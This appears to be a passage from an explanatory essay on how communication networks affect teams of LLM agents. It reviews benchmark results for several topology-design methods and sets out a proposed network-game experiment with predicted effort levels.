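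Using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, Agent Q-Mix answered an average of 72.7 per cent of questions correctly across seven benchmarks in coding, reasoning and mathematics. A single agent scored 48.7 per cent, and the best ready-made framework 68.6 per cent. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea with a scheduler called ACTS, which also uses each agent's role to choose its partners. Over nine benchmarks with the same model, ACTS scored 75.0 per cent and Agent Q-Mix 71.8 per cent, and ACTS used 15 per cent fewer tokens. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, ACTS scored 69.4 per cent and Agent Q-Mix 63.2 per cent.

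It is hard to say how much of this comes from the network. On the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, a single GPT-OSS-120B agent solved 20 per cent of the problems in tests by Jiang and colleagues and 87 per cent in tests by Li, Yu and colleagues. The second figure is higher than the 60 per cent that the three-agent Agent Q-Mix team scored in its original tests. Differences in set-up, perhaps in how much reasoning the model could do, therefore had a larger effect than the choice of network. Some of the test sets are also small. The AIME has 30 problems, and when both methods used GPT-OSS-120B, ACTS solved one more problem than Agent Q-Mix in each of the 2025 and 2026 competitions.

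Three agents can form only 64 networks of one-way links, so a designer could almost try them all. These results provide little evidence about whether a large team should have hubs.

The designer can also choose the whole network before the team starts, as in *Dynamic Generation of Multi LLM Agents Communication Topologies with Graph Diffusion Models* by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025). Their system first runs teams on many networks and trains a lightweight model to predict accuracy and token use from the links. For each new task, it then starts from a random network and uses those predictions to improve it step by step. Its average accuracy over six benchmarks was 85.7 per cent, compared with 84.5 for the best alternative.

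Selfish equilibria don't arise in these systems, because the agents share a common reward and so each one accounts for how its actions affect the others. A common reward does not guarantee a good outcome in every game, because agents can get stuck where none can improve the result alone. Suppose a team of two earns 3 if both communicate, 1 if neither does, and 0 if only one does. If both are silent, neither agent can raise the reward by starting alone. QMIX cannot represent this game exactly, because it assumes that one agent's best option does not depend on what the other chooses at the same moment.

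Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, examined 851 records of runs by teams of agents with a common goal and found that the type of failure was strongly associated with the communication network. In chains, early facts tended to get lost. Problems with checking the work were more common when one agent directed the others, and agents that all wrote to a shared pool tended to drift from the original specification. The networks came from different software frameworks, which could explain part of the association, but the patterns were similar in 408 further runs on a single framework.

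By this account, the 1,000-agent Fermat team would face two of these risks, since it had a hub and a shared store of notes. Unlike most teams, though, it could check each proof by computer, so its hub did not have to judge whether the work was correct.

### A direct test

The Cournot experiment shows that AI agents can play a linear-quadratic game, but with everyone linked it cannot show whether they respond to their position. A direct test would give four agents the payoff from the running example in larger units, so that they can choose whole numbers. Let e_i be agent i's effort, between 0 and 300. Its points in each round are

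e_i − e_i²/200 + (δ/100) × e_i × (total effort of its neighbours)

An agent without neighbours should choose 100. The theory predicts the following efforts for agents that help each other (δ = 0.1) and for rivals (δ = −0.3):

| Network and position | Selfish, δ = 0.1 | Best for the group, δ = 0.1 | Selfish, δ = −0.3 | Best for the group, δ = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No links | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
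| Star, centre | 134 | 182 | 14 | 0 |
| Star, leaf | 113 | 136 | 96 | 100 |
| Ring | 125 | 167 | 62.5 | 100 for two opposite agents, 0 for the others |
| All connected | 143 | 250 | 53 | 36 |

Agents that ignore their links would instead stay at 100 everywhere, and imitators in the star would drift towards a common level. Rivals in a star are an especially good test, because a selfish centre should almost stop working while the leaves carry on as before.

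The experiment should also include runs with δ = 0 in which agents can still see each other's effort. A selfish agent should then choose 100 whatever it sees, so any response to its neighbours measures imitation. Without such runs, researchers could mistake copying for best replies when δ = 0.1, since both make an agent work more when its neighbours do.

Experiments should also vary the agents' instructions, because these strongly affected Yao and colleagues' results. One group of agents should maximise its points in the current round, with new positions every round so that no agent can reward or punish another. Another group should maximise its total over many rounds with fixed partners. If the second group works harder than selfish agents are predicted to when δ = 0.1, its agents are probably cooperating.

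A capable model that knows the formula and the network can solve the four equations, so its success would show only that it can do algebra. A second version should therefore hide the formula and let agents learn from their scores, as deployed agents would have to. Observation links matter in this version, so the experimenter could keep the ring of interactions and vary whether agents see no one, their neighbours, or everyone.

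Testing whether agents respond to their whole position or just count their links requires two networks where agents have the same number of links but different neighbours. In a ring of six agents, each agent has two links, to neighbours who also have two. In a second network, two hubs each link to the same four agents, so those four also have two links each, but their neighbours have four. At δ = 0.1 the theory predicts actions of 125 in the ring and 130 for the four agents, which are too close to tell apart if behaviour is noisy. At δ = 0.15 it predicts 143 and 159, which are easier to distinguish.

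Testing the results about which network is best also requires stronger spillovers. With three links and δ = 0.1, the predicted total for the triangle, which leaves one agent out, is less than 1 per cent higher than for the star. At δ = 0.2, the predicted totals are 467 points for the triangle, 444 for the star and 422 for the line. Each group of four counts as one observation, because its members influence each other. If groups' totals varied by about 10 per cent, an experiment would need roughly 60 groups on each network to have a good chance of detecting the 23-point gap between the triangle and the star.
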